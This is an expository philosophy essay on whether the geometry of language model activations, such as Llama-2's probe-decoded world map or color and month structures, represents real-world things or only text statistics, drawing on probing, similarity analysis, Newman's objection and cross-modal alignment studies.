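# Structural resemblance between language model feature geometry and the world

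## The question and the background it needs

A large language model is a neural network that learns to continue text by training on an enormous amount of it. In several of these models, researchers have found patterns of activity whose arrangement matches that of things in the world. The plainest example is geographic. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of cities, lakes and buildings through Llama-2, a family of models from Meta, and recorded the activity each name produced. They then fitted a linear formula that converts this activity into a latitude and a longitude. The formula also roughly located places whose names were left out of the fitting, although Llama-2 had learned from text alone.

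This result may mean that the model represents the places, with some of its internal states being about Lyon and Lagos and where they lie. But the model may instead mirror how people write about places. Texts that mention Lyon probably mention Marseille more often than they mention Lagos, and if nearby cities generally appear together in texts, arranging city names by how often they appear together will produce something much like a map. Both accounts predict the map, so finding it is not enough to show which is right. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, raises the worry that the match between model and world could be a side effect of a match between the model and word statistics, which themselves match the world.

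Gurnee and Tegmark take their result as evidence that language models learn a coherent model of the process that generated the data, rather than only a mass of correlations. This contrast concerns how well organized the models' internal states are, and a compact, coherent map could still be a map of word usage rather than of the world.

### From text to activations

A language model takes in text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In Williams's example, "statistical relationship" might break into "stat", "istical" and "relationship". For any string, the model computes the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens before it, written P(token_i | token_1, …, token_i−1). In Millière and Buckner's (2026) example from *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a model given "To be or not to" might assign the highest probability to "be". Training compares the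 model's prediction with the token that came next and adjusts the network's weights, the numerical strengths of its connections, to make that token more probable in that context. The training corpus often contains trillions of words. To generate text, the model adds a likely token to the string and repeats the computation on the longer string.

The next-token prediction objective determines which outputs score well in training, but not how the network produces them. Some critics argue that because training rewards prediction, prediction must be all the system does. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy, the mistake of treating a system's training objective as a full description of the system.

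Each token enters the network as a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer then updates the vector, using information from other tokens through a mechanism called attention. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", the vector for "it" can come to reflect "class" in this way. In the Llama-2 models that Gurnee and Tegmark studied, a vector has between 4,096 and 8,192 entries, depending on model size. If each entry is treated as a coordinate, the vectors at a given layer are points in a space with that many dimensions, called the layer's activation space.

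Activation space has a geometry because its points lie at distances and in directions from one another. For example, the vectors for "country", "town" and "city" might form one cluster, and those for "income", "payment" and "costs" another some distance away. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) attributes this clustering to the training objective, which leads tokens that appear in similar contexts to have nearby vectors. In older symbolic AI programs, the symbol for a city was typically an arbitrary tag whose form held no information about the city. The arrangement of a language model's vectors is worth studying because their positions depend on patterns in the text.

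Pretraining, which trains a model only to predict text, produces a base model that continues text plausibly but follows instructions poorly. Companies turn it into a chatbot by training it further, first on sample exchanges and then on feedback about its own answers. In the method Williams describes, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and developers use that network's ratings to adjust the model's weights. For mathematics and code, the feedback can come from a program that checks the result. Such feedback can reward an answer for being true as well as likely, which may change what counts as success for the model. The Llama-2 models in the map experiment were base models, so predicting text was enough to produce the map.

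### Features and probes

A feature is a direction, region or curve in activation space that varies with some property of the input. The cluster of words for settlements is a region. A direction can correspond to latitude, so that the farther north a named place is, the farther along the direction its activation lies.

To find features, researchers often train a probe, a simple model that predicts a property from activations. Gurnee and Tegmark's main probes are linear. Let A be a table of activations with one row per place name and one column per coordinate of activation space, and let Y be a table of the true latitudes and longitudes. Fitting the probe means finding the weights W that minimize

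‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the squared error of the predicted coordinates. The second penalizes large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in the sample, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. To predict latitude, the trained probe multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight and adds the results, which amounts to measuring how far the activation lies along a single direction. Longitude has its own direction, and the two measurements together give a position on a flat map. Only the probe is trained on the true coordinates. Llama-2 doesn't receive them during the experiment, and its weights don't change.

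Good predictions on held-out names show that the activations contain information about location in a form that a weighted sum can extract. As Gurnee and Tegmark point out, they do not show that the model uses this information. Erasing information can help show whether a model uses it. For example, a probe can detect from a model's activations whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. Millière and Buckner cite experiments that then erased this information, after which the models became worse at making verbs agree with their subjects. This is evidence that the models used the information, which probing alone could not provide.

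### Proximal and distal content

The content of a state is what it is about, or represents. This content sets a standard of correctness. For example, a state that represents rain in Oslo is wrong if Oslo is dry.

A car's fuel gauge shows why it can be hard to determine what something represents, which is called its content. In a common design, a float rides on the fuel, and its height sets an electrical resistance that controls the current moving the needle. The needle responds directly to current, but drivers read it as showing fuel. Proximal content is about what directly reaches a system, here the current, while distal content is about something farther back along the causal chain, here the fuel. If the float sticks halfway while the tank runs dry, the needle is wrong if it represents fuel but right if it represents current.

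The information in a signal usually doesn't settle what the signal represents, because it covers too many things. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, held that a signal carries the information that something is so when the signal raises the probability of that to 1. Information in this sense passes along chains. If a sound guarantees that the doorbell is ringing, and the ringing guarantees that someone is pressing the button, the sound carries both pieces of information. Similarly, a working fuel gauge carries information about the current, the float and the fuel. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among the links in such a chain the problem of distal content. *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* poses it for perception: what makes a mental state about a snake, rather than about a snake-shaped impression on the retina?

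Dretske answered that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. An instrument gets its function from its designer, as Stich (1990) explains in *Building Belief* using the example of a thermostat. By the same reasoning, the fuel gauge represents fuel. Stich doubted that this answer would work for states that arise through learning. Suppose a rat has learned to press a bar for food whenever a light comes on. Some state of the rat correlates with the light, but it correlates equally with the closing of the switch behind the light and with the availability of food. Stich saw no way to decide which of these the state had the function of indicating. The latitude direction in Llama-2 raises much the same problem, because it arose through learning and no engineer gave it a function.

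The proximal candidates for what a language model's activations represent are tokens and their statistics, and the distal candidates are the colors, places, times or game boards that the text is about. Suppose nearly every text puts a village in the wrong valley, and a model's activations put it there too. The activations are wrong if they represent the village's location, but accurate if they represent how people write about it.

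### The octopus

The best-known argument for stopping at the text comes from *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), by the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020). They imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and chatting over an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It starts with no English and never sees the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus can pass for B by replying "Cool idea, great job!", which B often sent in response to similar wording. But when a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't give a useful answer.

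Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them, and those intentions concern things outside language. The octopus has only the expressions. More of them would not help, on this view, because nothing in them pairs a word with a thing. Likewise, they argue, a model trained on all the Java code on the website GitHub, with no record of what any program outputs, could not learn how to execute a program. They grant that test cases within the code, which pair inputs with outputs, could supply part of what is missing. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised the same worry in 1990, when he asked how anyone could learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every string of characters leads only to more strings.

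The octopus argument included a prediction about behavior that has held up poorly. When Bender and Koller prompted GPT-2, an OpenAI model of the time, with the bear emergency, it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots answer such requests sensibly, and Millière and Buckner report that leading models reliably pass short, controlled Turing tests, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. Bender and Koller also thought that an octopus that hadn't learned meaning could keep up only by memorizing infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But language models have a limited capacity for memorization and produce text that appears nowhere in their training data, so they must use something more compact than a table of replies. A defender of the argument can answer that current chatbots have learned from feedback, and often from images,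 so they are no longer confined to text as the octopus was.

The remaining challenge is about content. Bender and Koller were concerned with understanding language, and Williams notes that whether a model has internal representations of real things is strictly a different question, though their story raises a similar difficulty for it. Applied to representation, the story invites the inference that a model's internal states can represent only text, because its inputs, outputs and training data are all text.

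The inference moves from what the system has direct contact with to what its states represent, so it needs the further assumption that states can represent only what the system directly meets. That assumption is too strong, because it would mean that the fuel gauge can represent only electric current, not fuel. A more careful version requires only the right sort of causal link to the thing represented. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in a later post also titled *The Vector Grounding Problem*, think text can provide that link, because the people who write it live in the world and the world shapes what they write. They add that humans too learn about quarks and ancient cities through long indirect chains. Williams sees a significant hurdle, which is that people constantly write about things that are absent, past or fictional, so the appearance of a word is often a poor sign that the thing it names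 is nearby.

Many leading models now take images as well as text, so the challenge concerns text-only models or text-only stages of training. Adding images doesn't automatically remove the difficulty because, as Coelho Mollo and Millière observe, a model that takes in pixels still needs the right learning history for its states to represent more than patterns of pixels.

The map in Llama-2 suggests a reply to the octopus story that does not rest on causal links alone. Suppose A and B often mention how long it takes to walk between places such as the spring, the beach and the hut, and the octopus's internal states for those words come to be arranged as the places are on the island. The octopus still could not recognize the spring if someone showed it one. But its states would share the island's layout, and the octopus story gives no reason to think that a shared layout could never help to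 make them about the island.

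## What it means for a model's geometry to resemble a structure in the world

The octopus's internal states would share the island's layout if the states could be paired with places so that the relations among the states mirrored those among the places. Such a pairing is a structural correspondence. It can be exact or approximate, and experiments on language models support only approximate ones.

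### Exact and approximate matches

Take a set of things in the world and a relation R that holds between some of them, such as "is north of". Take also a set of internal states with a relation S, such as "lies farther along a certain direction in activation space". A function f that assigns a state to each thing is an isomorphism if it uses every state exactly once and if, for any two things x and y,

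R(x, y) if and only if S(f(x), f(y))

Oslo is north of Rome, so the state for Oslo must lie farther along the direction than the state for Rome.

To apply this definition, we must first name the relations. In *The Allegory of Isomorphism*, Isaac (2019) compares the whole numbers with the fractions. We can pair the two sets one to one with nothing left over, so they are isomorphic if we ignore any relations between their members. But no pairing preserves their order, because another fraction lies between any two fractions, while no whole number lies between 2 and 3.

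A structural match is easy to find if we can invent the relation after choosing the mapping. In *Structural Representation Is Analog Representation*, Maley imagines assigning 0 °C to a height of 12 cm, 1 °C to 44 cm and 2 °C to 5 cm. This makes a useless thermometer, but the mapping preserves order if we define a new ordering of heights in which 12 comes first, then 44, then 5. Critics conclude from such cases that structural matches are trivial. Experimenters can avoid the crudest version of this problem by choosing which relations to compare before they look at the data, for example distance between activations and distance in kilometers.

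Isomorphism also requires equal numbers of items on both sides, which is often too much to ask. Maley describes a thermometer whose liquid rises from 0 to 100 cm in steps of 1 cm. It has 101 possible heights for a continuous range of temperatures, so 20.2 °C and 20.4 °C may share a height. The order still carries over in one direction:

if t₁ ≤ t₂, then f(t₁) ≤ f(t₂)

A homomorphism is a mapping that preserves relations but may send several things to the same state. Maley argues that structural representation generally needs only a homomorphism, and that the size of the steps gives the representation's resolution. By this standard, a model's map could still count as a structural representation if it places two neighboring villages at the same point.

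Both definitions are all-or-nothing, so one misplaced city would break the match. A graded version starts from distances. Write d_W(x, y) for the distance between two things in the world and d_M(x, y) for the distance between the model's activations for them. A perfect scale model would satisfy d_M(x, y) = c · d_W(x, y) for every pair, with a single constant c. A weaker condition keeps only the order of the distances:

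if d_W(x, y) < d_W(z, w), then d_M(x, y) < d_M(z, w)

The graded version measures how nearly this holds, usually with a correlation that equals 1 when the two orders are identical. Distance-based studies of language models establish this graded version, and only for the items they sampled. Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) therefore call the arrangements they compared in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* "partially second-order isomorphic".

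### The shapes of states

The term "second-order isomorphism" comes from the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman, who used it in a 1970 study of how people remember the shapes of US states. Most Americans can say whether Colorado is shaped more like Wyoming or like Florida without looking at a map. One possible explanation is first-order resemblance, in which an individual representation resembles its object, so something in the head would be shaped like Colorado. *Renewing the respect for similarity* objects that this only postpones the problem, because something would still have to interpret the inner picture.

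Shepard and Chipman looked for a match between how representations relate to each other and how the objects they represent relate to each other. In their example, the representation of a square need not be square, but it should be closer to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a green flash.

Shepard and Chipman chose 15 US states, which make 105 pairs, and asked people to order the pairs from most to least similar in shape. In one condition people saw only the states' names and had to rely on memory. In the other they saw the outlines. The two orderings agreed closely, and both reflected identifiable features of the outlines, such as how straight the borders were. Shepard and Chipman concluded that the relations among people's internal representations of the states parallel the relations among the shapes. They could conclude this without knowing what any single representation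 was like.

An ordering of pairs by distance greatly restricts the possible structures when there are many items. Shepard showed this in 1962 by reconstructing 15 points in a plane from only the rank order of their distances. *The psychophysical dimensions of similarity among random shapes* describes this method, nonmetric multidimensional scaling, as a breakthrough because researchers did not first have to turn judgments of "more similar" into exact distances.

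Shepard and Chipman inferred the relations among representations from people's judgments, so those relations had to affect behavior. Researchers studying language models instead measure the distances between activations directly, and those distances may not affect what the model does. Choe (2002), in *Second Order Isomorphism*, raised a similar worry about brains. If two representations merely stand in a relation, some further process has to read that relation, and then something has to read the result. Choe proposed making the relation active, so that one representation switches on the other.

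### Comparing distances by rank

Representational similarity analysis, a technique from neuroscience, applies Shepard and Chipman's idea to activity inside a network. The researcher records an activation for each item, computes the distances between every pair of activations and between every pair of items in the world, and correlates the two lists of distances, without comparing any activation directly with an item.

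Suppose a model's activations had two coordinates, and the words "red", "orange", "yellow" and "blue" produced the points (0, 0), (1, 2), (4, 3) and (2, −6). These numbers are invented. To represent the colors themselves, we can use CIELAB, a color coordinate system in which distance approximates the difference people see. Its three coordinates run from dark to light, from green to red and from blue to yellow. Common screen versions of the four colors lie at about (53, 80, 67), (75, 24, 79), (97, −22, 94) and (32, 79, −108).

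The distance between "red" and "orange" in the model is √(1² + 2²) = 2.24. In CIELAB it is √(22² + 56² + 12²) = 61. The other pairs work the same way:

| Pair | Model distance | Rank | CIELAB distance | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red–orange | 2.24 | 1 | 61 | 2 |
| orange–yellow | 3.16 | 2 | 53 | 1 |
| red–yellow | 5.00 | 3 | 114 | 3 |
| red–blue | 6.32 | 4 | 176 | 4 |
| orange–blue | 8.06 | 5 | 200 | 5 |
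| yellow–blue | 9.22 | 6 | 235 | 6 |

Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, compares the two columns of ranks. With n pairs and a difference in rank of δ for each pair,

ρ = 1 − 6Σδ² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 2) / (6 × 35) = 0.94

To see whether 0.94 is impressive, we can shuffle the words among the four points and recompute the correlation. Only the original of the 24 possible assignments reaches 0.94, so the probability of doing this well by chance is 1/24, or about 0.04, the smallest probability four words can give. If "blue" stays put and the three warm colors trade places in any way, ρ never falls below 0.6, so much of the score reflects blue's distance from the rest. A high correlation in a real study can likewise come from coarse groups that have little order inside them.

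The results of Cowley and colleagues show how much the shuffled baseline can matter. They compared two domains inside one small model, Google's Gemma 2, rather than comparing the model with the world. One domain contained 18 words and phrases for states of water, such as "frost" and "boiling water", and the other contained temperatures in Celsius. For each concept, they averaged activations over texts that express it and subtracted the average over texts that do not. They then took the differences between concepts, such as between icy and boiling water, and tested whether differences that were similar to each other in one domain were also similar in the other.

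The correlation was 0.62. Shuffled labels still gave 0.31 on average, because two steps that share an endpoint resemble each other whatever the labels. Since 95% of shuffles fell below 0.41, the match was real, but weaker than it would seem against a baseline of zero. Although the two domains had similar arrangements, their matching steps pointed in almost unrelated directions. The cosine between those steps averaged only 0.07, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

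Comparing distances cannot detect a difference in direction. If we rotate the four invented points, reflect them, shift them all by the same amount or double the distances between them, every rank in the table stays the same. A map with east and west swapped would therefore match the real one perfectly. The ranks also stay the same under any stretching that keeps the distances in the same order. Instead of straight-line distance, many studies use cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, measured from the origin. It doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths, but it can change when all the points shift together.

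### Centered kernel alignment

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) keeps more information about the sizes of distances. Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, use it to compare activations with CIELAB. They begin by converting each distance d into a similarity:

K(i, j) = exp(−d(i, j)² / 2σ²)

Here σ is the median distance in the set. Identical items get a similarity of 1, items at the median distance get 0.61, and items twice as far apart get 0.14. We compute these similarities for the model and for the world, which gives two square tables. We then center each table by subtracting from each entry the averages of its row and column and adding back the overall average. To put the tables on a common scale, we divide each one by the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Multiplying matching entries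 and adding up the products gives the CKA score, which is 1 if the tables are identical.

The four colors have a CKA of 0.99, which is higher than their rank correlation. The one disagreement in rank involves two pairs with nearly equal distances in CIELAB, and it barely lowers CKA. But shuffling the labels on these points still gives an average CKA of 0.53, so CKA also needs a baseline.

CKA ignores rotation, reflection and uniform scaling, and with straight-line distances it also ignores shifts. Loyola and colleagues consider it suited to testing which colors lie close to each other rather than exactly how far apart they are. Cowley and colleagues chose ranks over CKA because cosine distance is a poor guide to how much two distant concepts differ in meaning, although the order of the distances is still reliable.

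### Decoding a structure and matching it

A linear probe, like the one that found the map in Llama-2, works differently, because its designer gives it the answer during fitting. The usual score is

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is a true value such as a latitude, ŷ is the probe's prediction and ȳ is the average of the true values. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than guessing the average every time.

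A probe can add geometry that the activations lack. If each of the four color words has its own coordinate, so that "red" is (1, 0, 0, 0), "orange" is (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on, then all six pairs of colors are the same distance apart, √2. The probe can still reproduce the CIELAB coordinates exactly by using the four rows of coordinates as its weights, in which case the color space comes entirely from the labels.

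Testing on held-out words exposes this trick, since the probe has no useful weight for a fifth word's coordinate, but a subtler version can pass the test. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that Llama-2 might have a separate feature for membership in each country and no map. The probe could then learn a latitude and longitude for each country and place every held-out city at the center of the right one. The result would look like a decent world map, but the countries' relative positions would come only from the probe.

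To check, Gurnee and Tegmark held out whole countries from the probe's training data. For each place, they measured error as the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was, so random guessing scores 0.5. In the largest Llama-2 model, the average error was 0.071 when the probe had been trained on other places in the same country and 0.164 when it had not. The probe tended to put a held-out country in the right direction but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself has spatial features, since features for multi-country regions or other groups that cross national borders could produce the same result.

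A probe can also detect a structure that is only a small part of how the activations are arranged. Suppose we add a third coordinate to the invented points, with the value 20 for "orange", which is also a fruit, and 0 for the other words. The rank correlation with CIELAB drops from 0.94 to −0.09, and CKA drops from 0.99 to 0.32, below its shuffled average of 0.50. A probe can still read the colors as well as before by giving the fruit coordinate a weight of zero. In Llama-2, a probe can draw on thousands of coordinates. Matching distances are therefore stronger evidence than successful decoding that the activations as a whole are arranged like the world. But a poor match in distances doesn't show that the structure is absent, because other things the model has learned about the words may obscure it.

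A probe is also insensitive to more kinds of distortion. Suppose an invertible matrix B stretches or shears the activations A, turning them into AB. The weights B⁻¹W then give the same predictions that W gave, because AB · B⁻¹W = AW. A map stretched a hundredfold from north to south would decode perfectly, although its distances would be badly wrong. The penalty on large weights makes the probe somewhat sensitive to these distortions.

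One way to narrow the gap is to restrict what the probe can read. Gurnee and Tegmark kept only the principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, which cut the number of weights in the probe by a factor of 100 to 1,000. As they added components back, the rank correlation between predicted and true coordinates rose much faster than R². They infer that the dominant directions contain the order of places, and that the probe needs its extra weights to convert the model's coordinates into latitude and longitude.

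## Why resemblance alone does not settle what is represented

Since the 1920s, philosophers have objected to concluding that one thing represents another just because their structures match. Their objections would apply even if the distances between a model's activations perfectly matched the distances between cities.

### Newman's objection

In 1927 Bertrand Russell argued that we can know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions. From the notes we hear, for example, we can infer that their causes form a series corresponding to pitch, but not what those causes are like in themselves. The mathematician Max Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, replied that this would leave us knowing almost nothing. His argument has four steps:

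1. Two systems have the same structure if they are isomorphic.
2. On Russell's own definition, a relation is just the set of pairs (or larger groups) that it holds between.
3. Take any set of things and any structure with the same number of members. We can match them up however we like and list the pairs of things that the structure requires. That list is a relation, and it gives the things that structure.
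4. So if we know only that some relation or other gives the world a certain structure, we know only how many things the world contains.

Any four objects have every network structure that four points can form, provided any set of pairs counts as a relation. For example, a spoon, a river, the Moon and a hat form a ring under the relation that holds between spoon and river, river and Moon, Moon and hat, and hat and spoon. Removing the last pair turns the ring into a chain. Four objects form six pairs, and each pair can be included or left out, so there are 2⁶ = 64 such relations, which cover every possible network. By the same reasoning, any hundred grains of sand share the layout of a hundred cities. The activations for the cities' names share it too, but that alone does not show that they represent the cities.

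Newman answered the objection that a bare list of pairs isn't a real relation by calling four events a, α, β and γ and asking for a relation that connects a with each of the others and connects nothing else. "Has a name from a different alphabet" does this, and it is more than a list. We can't dismiss this relation as trivial if all we know about relations is which things they connect, because that gives us no basis for calling some of them important. Newman concluded that Russell had to allow direct knowledge of at least one relation, such as causal proximity between events. Isaac reads a letter from Russell to Newman as accepting the criticism, although Landini (2018), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that the published letter is missing a crucial "not".

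Newman's objection doesn't make the experiments on language models trivial. He accepted that a claim about structure can be informative when it concerns a definite relation, such as distance. Few sets of a hundred things would have the same pattern of distances as a hundred cities. Linear probes come closer to the trivial case because fitting determines which direction counts as latitude, so only their accuracy on held-out names is informative.

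### Resemblance has no direction

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a different difficulty in his 1968 book *Languages of Art*. If a portrait resembles the Duke of Wellington, the Duke resembles the portrait to the same degree, yet he doesn't represent it. Goodman also noted that a painting of a castle is more like other paintings than like the castle.

An isomorphism can always be reversed, so it doesn't settle which side represents the other. A homomorphism does have a direction, because it can send several things to one, but that direction doesn't settle the question either. In Maley's thermometer, several temperatures share a height, so the many-to-one mapping runs from what is represented to what represents it. A language model produces slightly different activations for "Paris" in different sentences, so here the mapping runs the other way, from the activations to the city they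 represent.

Goodman's argument does not rule out that resemblance matters when combined with something that has a direction, such as a system's use of one structure to deal with another.

### Twelve points on a circle

Even if we grant that the activations do the representing, we still have to say which activation represents which thing. Suppose a model's activations for the names of the months form a circle of twelve evenly spaced points, and we want to match the points with the months so that neighboring months get neighboring points. January can go to any of the twelve points. February must then go to one of the two points next to January's, and that choice fixes the other ten months. So 12 × 2 = 24 matchings preserve the neighbor relation.

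Twelve points on a circle can be matched to the months in 12! = 479,001,600 ways, and only 24 of these keep consecutive months next to each other. But one of the 24 puts January where July should be, and another runs the year backward. The circle also fits the hours on a clock face and the twelve pitch classes of Western music (C, C sharp and so on up to B, then back to C), each in 24 ways.

Suppose a model's activations for the twelve months are evenly spaced around a circle. The distances between them don't determine which point represents January, because every point has the same set of distances to the other eleven. Rotating and reflecting the circle gives 24 matchings of points to months that preserve these distances, and a rank correlation between distances in the model and distances in the calendar would equal 1 for all of them. Experimenters can tell the points apart because they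 label each activation with the word that produced it, but this only connects the activation to the word "January" and doesn't explain what connects it to the month.

Uneven spacing would help identify the correct matching if it appeared in both the model and the world. If the gap between December and January were wider than the others in the model and also in some real relation among the months, only the correct matching and its mirror image would fit. A second shared irregularity could rule out the mirror image. Random unevenness in the activations wouldn't help, since it would only give an arbitrary matching a slightly better score than the rest.

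### Restricting the relations

One way to avoid Newman's conclusion is to restrict which relations count. The philosopher David Lewis held that only natural relations are eligible when we interpret a representation. Isaac thinks the relations need no such special status. On his view, anyone who claims an isomorphism already assumes some structure on both sides, and needs a reason to expect the match, such as a mechanism that carries structure from one side to the other.

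His example is the work of David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who recorded from cells in the visual cortex of cats in the late 1950s. They knew that nerves carried the layout of the visual scene from the eye to the cortex, but not which features the cells responded to. Spots of light and dark produced no response. Then someone pushed a slide too far into the projector, a line moved across the screen, and a cell fired. Hubel and Wiesel had to find the feature among those that could affect the cell through its wiring, rather than invent one to match the cell's activity.

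A causal restriction rules out the grains of sand, because no process leads from them to Llama-2's activations. It helps less in choosing between cities and text. The causal chain from cities to activations runs through what people wrote, so how often city names appear together is also part of the chain, and closer to the model. If those frequencies have the same layout as the cities, both candidates satisfy the restriction. The restriction also doesn't reduce the 24 matchings, since the relations around a circle are just as causal after we rotate it. To reduce them, we need a link between particular points and particular things.

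### Anchoring some points

If something besides resemblance ties one point to January, only two ways to match the points to months remain, one for each direction around the circle. Tying a second point to February leaves only one. Tying it to July instead would leave both, because July lies opposite January and stays in place when the order reverses. On a flat map, tying three points to their cities is enough to place any number of others, provided the three don't lie on a line. Resemblance can thus extend a few connections to many points, but those first connections need some other explanation, such as a sensor or the history of a name.

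Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2024), in *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, tested how far anchors can reach, using photographs in place of things. They compared 14 language models with 14 vision models, which turn images into vectors. For each concept, they averaged the vision model's vectors for many pictures and the language model's vectors for the word in many Wikipedia sentences. They then used some of the concepts as anchors to find the matrix R that minimizes

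‖RA − B‖, subject to RᵀR = I

where A holds the image vectors and B the word vectors. The condition allows R to rotate or reflect the image space but not to stretch it, so the mapping can succeed only if the two spaces already have similar shapes. Applying R to the pictures of a new concept gives a point in the word space, and the test is whether the right word is nearby.

The best pair of models put the right word among the nearest 100, out of 79,059 candidates, for 64.1% of new concepts. Random guessing would score 0.15%, and a mapping based only on word length and frequency scored 0.61%. When the researchers shuffled the words among their vectors, the score was 0.11%. Larger language models did better, and as few as 297 anchors gave results well above chance.

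However, the match was fairly coarse. The nearest word was the right one for only about 1 in 20 concepts, and Li and colleagues note that a neighborhood of 100 words corresponds roughly to a broad class of meanings. The best vision model was also trained on pictures that people had sorted into categories, which could have brought human concepts into its space. A vision model trained without labels, by filling in missing parts of images, still reached about 55%, which is better evidence that photographs and text share a structure that neither model got from the other.

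### Matching without anchors

A triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 6 matches a copy of itself in only one way, whereas an equilateral triangle matches in six. A structure that is large and irregular enough may need no anchors to fix which parts correspond.

In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) argues against the view that language models can learn how words relate to each other but not what they refer to. He argues that models can't memorize most of their training text, so they have to guess missing words, and guessing well requires a model of how concepts are related. The resulting geometry is similar to geometries from other sources, including other languages, vision models and brain recordings. When two geometries are similar enough, an algorithm can align them without labeled pairs, giving each word a counterpart in the other space. Søgaard calls this weak referential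 semantics because it connects words to a representation of the world, rather than to the world itself as strong referential semantics would.

Søgaard replies to Newman that cosine distance fixes the relation in advance and that the matches are at best homomorphisms. This addresses the charge of triviality but not the problem of symmetry, because all 24 matchings of the circle preserve the fixed distance. The argument therefore depends on whether real geometries are irregular enough, and similar enough in their details, to match in only one way.

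Søgaard's main example is programs that have produced bilingual dictionaries by aligning the word vectors of two languages, without any translations to guide them. He infers that the models must have learned more than relations among words. But both sets of vectors come from text, so the success could mean only that the two languages arrange their words alike. Matching text with images is a better test. It also bears on a second thought experiment by Bender and Koller, in which a system has English text and unlinked photos and must answer questions about a photo. Li and colleagues, who include Søgaard, argue that Bender and Koller's argument fails if the text and image spaces can be aligned with little or no supervision.

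Li and colleagues tried several algorithms that use no anchors, and all of them failed. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, had more success. They computed the similarities X between concepts in a vision model and the similarities Y between the same concepts in a language model, and looked for the reordering π that minimizes

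Σ l(X(i, j), Y(π(i), π(j)))

where l measures how much two similarities differ and the sum covers all pairs of concepts. The search is hard, because even 30 concepts have 30!, or about 3 × 10³², possible orderings. Across 33 vision models and 27 language models, Schnaus and colleagues found matchings well above chance for many sets of concepts. But accuracy varied greatly with the choice of concepts, and they developed a method for selecting sets that were likely to work. A good match for an arbitrary set isn't guaranteed.

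Later measurements suggest why. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026), Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues took 1,024 captioned images and checked how many of each image's ten nearest neighbors in a vision model were also neighbors of its caption in a language model. The best pairs of models shared a little over 30% of neighbors, compared with about 1% expected by chance. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić found a match above chance in all 204 pairs of models they tested. Neighborhoods matched substantially, but the overall layouts did not become more alike as models grew. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports that agreement is strong for broad classes but weaker for the ordering of items within a class. The shared structure may therefore be enough to separate dogs from aircraft but not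 a beagle from a terrier, and picking out January requires the finer kind of distinction.

Better models might close this gap. Koepke and colleagues found that agreement levels off among recent language models, but Herbst and colleagues found that it still rises with ability when the captions are detailed (a correlation of 0.66 across 21 models). They also found that two language models share about five neighbors in ten. Goodman's point about paintings applies here. If the closest match decided what a model represents, a language model would represent other language models before anything in a photograph.

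One of Eichholtz's three objections to Søgaard's proposal, in *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics*, is that the methods for aligning the spaces introduce "semantic contamination". Labeled pairs are an obvious source, since whoever pairs a picture of an apple with the word "apple" has already supplied the reference that the system was supposed to discover. Blind matching avoids most of this contamination, but Schnaus and colleagues still averaged images that people had already sorted into classes.

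Eichholtz also argues that a geometric match is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. Søgaard could accept that it isn't necessary, since he thinks that communicative chains fix the reference of proper names more naturally than structure does. The objection to sufficiency is harder to answer, because a unique match determines how to pair the members of two sets only once we have chosen the sets. The points in a vision model's space might represent only patterns of pixels, as Coelho Mollo and Millière warn, and word statistics might match the language model's space better than any set of images does.

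The remaining objection is that the vectors lack the right historical and normative relations to the things they supposedly refer to. In *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) similarly object that Søgaard overlooks the difference between language as people use it and the inert strings of symbols stored in books and on hard drives. Even if models can acquire these historical and normative relations, it is hard to see how structural resemblance could supply them. If someone built an exact replica of the island after the octopus had finished learning, the octopus's states would match the replica as well as the original, even though it had learned only from messages about the original.

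## When a system uses the resemblance: theories of structural representation

Most philosophers who base representation on structure now hold that a structure represents something when a system relies on the match between the two and succeeds partly because of it. For example, a street map of Madison, Wisconsin, would fit a replica of the city just as well, but visitors use it to get around the real city, and they find their hotels because its lines match the streets there.

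### How use entered the theory

The philosopher Chris Swoyer argued in 1991 that when the relations among the parts of a representation mirror those among the parts of a thing, we can reason about the representation and apply our conclusions to the thing. For example, we can use a ruler and a map to work out how far apart two towns are without visiting either. But someone has to do the measuring and reasoning, and there is no such person inside a brain or a neural network.

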